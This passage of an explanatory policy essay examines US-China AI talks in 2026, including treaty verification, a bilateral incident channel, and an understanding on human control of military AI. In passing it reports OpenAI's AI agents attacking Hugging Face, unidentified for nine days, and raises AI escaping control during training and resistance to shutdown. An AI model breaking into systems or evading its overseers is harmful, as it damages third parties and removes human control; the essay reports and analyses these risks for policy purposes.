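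Their argument depends on the claim that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They cite China's record on trade agreements, Soviet violations of nuclear treaties, and Germany's secret rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles. These are good reasons not to rely on a Chinese promise, but they are weaker evidence that China would break an agreement that inspectors could check, because a government's choice to cheat depends partly on whether it expects to be caught.

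The two motives also conflict. If a treaty slowed the United States more than China, China would have a reason to comply, since it would lose that benefit if inspectors caught it cheating and the United States withdrew. It might still cheat if it thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone noticed, or that the United States would not respond. How much warning inspectors could give therefore matters more than whether China is honest.

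German rearmament is a more awkward precedent for supporters of verification. Dodge and Hochberg stress that the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to act. Perfect inspection would not have changed that. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if a government received a clear report of cheating but decided that sanctions would cost too much or that an attack was too dangerous.

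The other half of their case is that verification is "almost impossible" with AI. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. They add that nobody can usefully inspect or cap chip time, the files that make up a model, or engineering talent. (This passage comes from the middle part of the article, which they say Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote from a conversation with one of them.)

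The example is a sound objection to a treaty on how people use finished models. A limit on training would require inspectors to check how the company made the model, not to tell a legal brief from a fraudulent email. On chip time, Harack and colleagues expect checks on data centres to be possible after a few years of serious effort, but Baker and colleagues think that states could evade the technical methods for now. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore closer to the truth about what inspectors could do now than about what they could do after a serious research programme.

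The difference between open and closed societies affects which checks would be fair. Calling a journalist is much riskier for a whistleblower in Shenzhen than for one in California, so a treaty that relied on whistleblowers would expose American cheating more often than Chinese cheating. Monitoring devices on data centre networks would work equally well in both countries, provided that both let inspectors install and maintain them.

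Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled staff. They cite estimates that the resulting advantage might last five to ten years. But their own evidence shows that such controls can be evaded. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. To close these gaps, governments would have to know where chips go and who rents them, which is much of what a treaty's inspectors would need to know. And if the advantage is only temporary, Washington may get better treaty terms while it lasts than afterwards.

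### The talks from May to September 2026

In 2026 the two governments began to discuss AI more formally, though they did not discuss inspection in public. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him explaining that the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead". The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that there would be a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

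Daley's claim that a confident leader has little reason to join can still hold despite Bessent's remark, because the United States gave up little by talking, whereas declaring its training runs would have reduced its lead. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that former American officials valued the talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could read the same article, which gave them a reason to say less. This is the mildest form of the transparency-security trade-off.

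Pressure for stronger measures came partly from inside the AI industry. In July, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is some evidence that people who work on AI will speak up about its dangers, which whistleblower programmes depend on. On 23 September, according to the Associated Press, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so it could not force either of them to accept inspectors.

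Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, that the American government would press the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to create any new organisation to oversee AI.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and together prevent misuse of the technology, according to the Chinese account described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The White House published a fact sheet on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both. The texts agree on almost everything except the name of the technology. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by or in November, and a "bilateral communication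 channel" for incidents.

Neither passage mentions limits, inspectors or data that one country must give the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would report. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts saw some value in the working groups it created.

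### What an incident channel can do

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the limited test ban. They could agree on it quickly because a hotline does not require either side to open a secret site. It lets one government explain what has happened, and the other decides whether to believe it.

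VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported several specialists' views on what the new channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

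The Hugging Face attack shows why the domestic part is essential. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the American government would have had nothing to report in that time. China would have known only that someone in the United States might be attacking it. Beijing could still have used the channel to ask about the attack, which might have led OpenAI to check its records sooner.

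A government could use the channel as a weak test of its rival's honesty. Suppose China's investigators found ten serious intrusions by American AI agents in one year, and Washington had already reported eight of them. China might estimate that Washington was reporting about 80% of such incidents. That estimate would be too high if American officials mainly reported the intrusions they expected China to find. It also wouldn't cover accidents inside American laboratories, which may be the best early warnings of permanent loss of control.

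Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Daley's terms, this is a difficult position, because the leader hopes to keep an advantage that its rival hopes is temporary.

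### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about Trump and Xi's next meeting, to be held in Shenzhen, China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried a Reuters report on his prepared text. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, and that the incident channel would let the two governments alert each other to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

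An exchange of testing methods would be modest but useful. If American and Chinese laboratories tested for resistance to shutdown in similar ways, each government could better understand the other's results, and a later treaty would need some such common standard. But a country could learn the other's methods and still not disclose that one of its own models had failed.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The restriction may have slowed Chinese developers, but export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent later said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build a domestic supply. If it succeeds, foreign sales records would be less useful to inspectors trying to count China's chips.

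Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Earlier that day, Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle it, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. The day before, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global rules an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop them.

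In the meeting, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on China's official news agency, reported no proposal from him for checking compliance. Xi's language was more cooperative than Trump's, but supporting cooperation in general is easier than letting American inspectors into a Chinese data centre. China's attitude to inspection is largely untested, because the US has not publicly asked for inspections.

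Trump sounded readier to cooperate after the meeting. At a press conference on 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump may object to international organisations but not to a bargain between the two leading powers, which would reconcile these statements and fit his government's request to the G20. The leader's incentive would remain a problem, since a president who thinks that the winner takes everything has little reason to warn the runner-up.

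TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that Trump also said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, although he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would give future inspectors fewer countries to search for American computing power and make them more dependent on permission from Washington.

### Humans in military decisions

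Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him, alongside the Chinese account, as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The official Chinese version refers only to keeping AI under human control and does not mention limits on military systems. No joint text has resolved the difference, so it is safer to call this an understanding reported by one side than an agreement.

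In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover many more operations, which makes it more ambitious but vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

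Even with a clear definition, human control would be hard to check. An inspector might see an officer approving targets, but an officer who had to approve 200 an hour would have 18 seconds for each and might accept whatever the machine recommended. To find out how much the officer decided, the inspector would need records of what the officer saw and how often he refused, and an army would be very reluctant to give those to its main rival. Both armies also have reasons to move faster. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an American Autonomous Warfare Command.

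The understanding would not prevent a state from gaining a decisive military advantage, because the state could use superintelligence to disarm its rivals while a human approved every step. It might reduce the chance that a faulty system starts a war without a human decision. It does nothing about an AI system that escapes during training in a civilian laboratory.

### Notification, promises and verification

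The table sorts the steps of 2026 by what each asks of a government.

| Step | What it involves | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (announced in September) | Talking | Nothing to check |
| Incident channel (agreed in September) | Notification of serious incidents | Only by comparing reports with what it discovers itself |
| Exchange of testing practices (expected in November) | Sharing knowledge | It could study the methods, but not confirm how laboratories use them |
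| Humans in military decisions (reported in November) | A promise | No method announced |
| "Joint guardrails" (announced in November) | A promise to agree on something later | No content announced |

None of these steps includes verification. No government has publicly agreed to admit foreign inspectors, have its chips counted, or give advance notice of its training runs. Scher and colleagues proposed a gradual route in which secure lines between officials were only an early stage. In 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a line but went no further.

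The steps could still be useful without verification. The dialogue could give officials a place to discuss what a warning arrangement would require, and staff who handled real incidents together would learn whose reports they could trust. If both countries required their companies to report incidents at home, they would also create some of the records that inspectors might later want to see. The danger is that leaders will regard a telephone line and a broad promise as enough without verification.

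Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. News reports from Shenzhen described the leaders' meeting but no separate session of officials, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. At the start of December, about two weeks before the summit, the US government had just warned companies that doing business with China was becoming riskier, according to Mediafax's *SUA, aviz împotriva comerțului cu China*. The US also opposed creating any new G20 body to oversee AI, so a first agreement on inspection was most likely to come from its talks with China.
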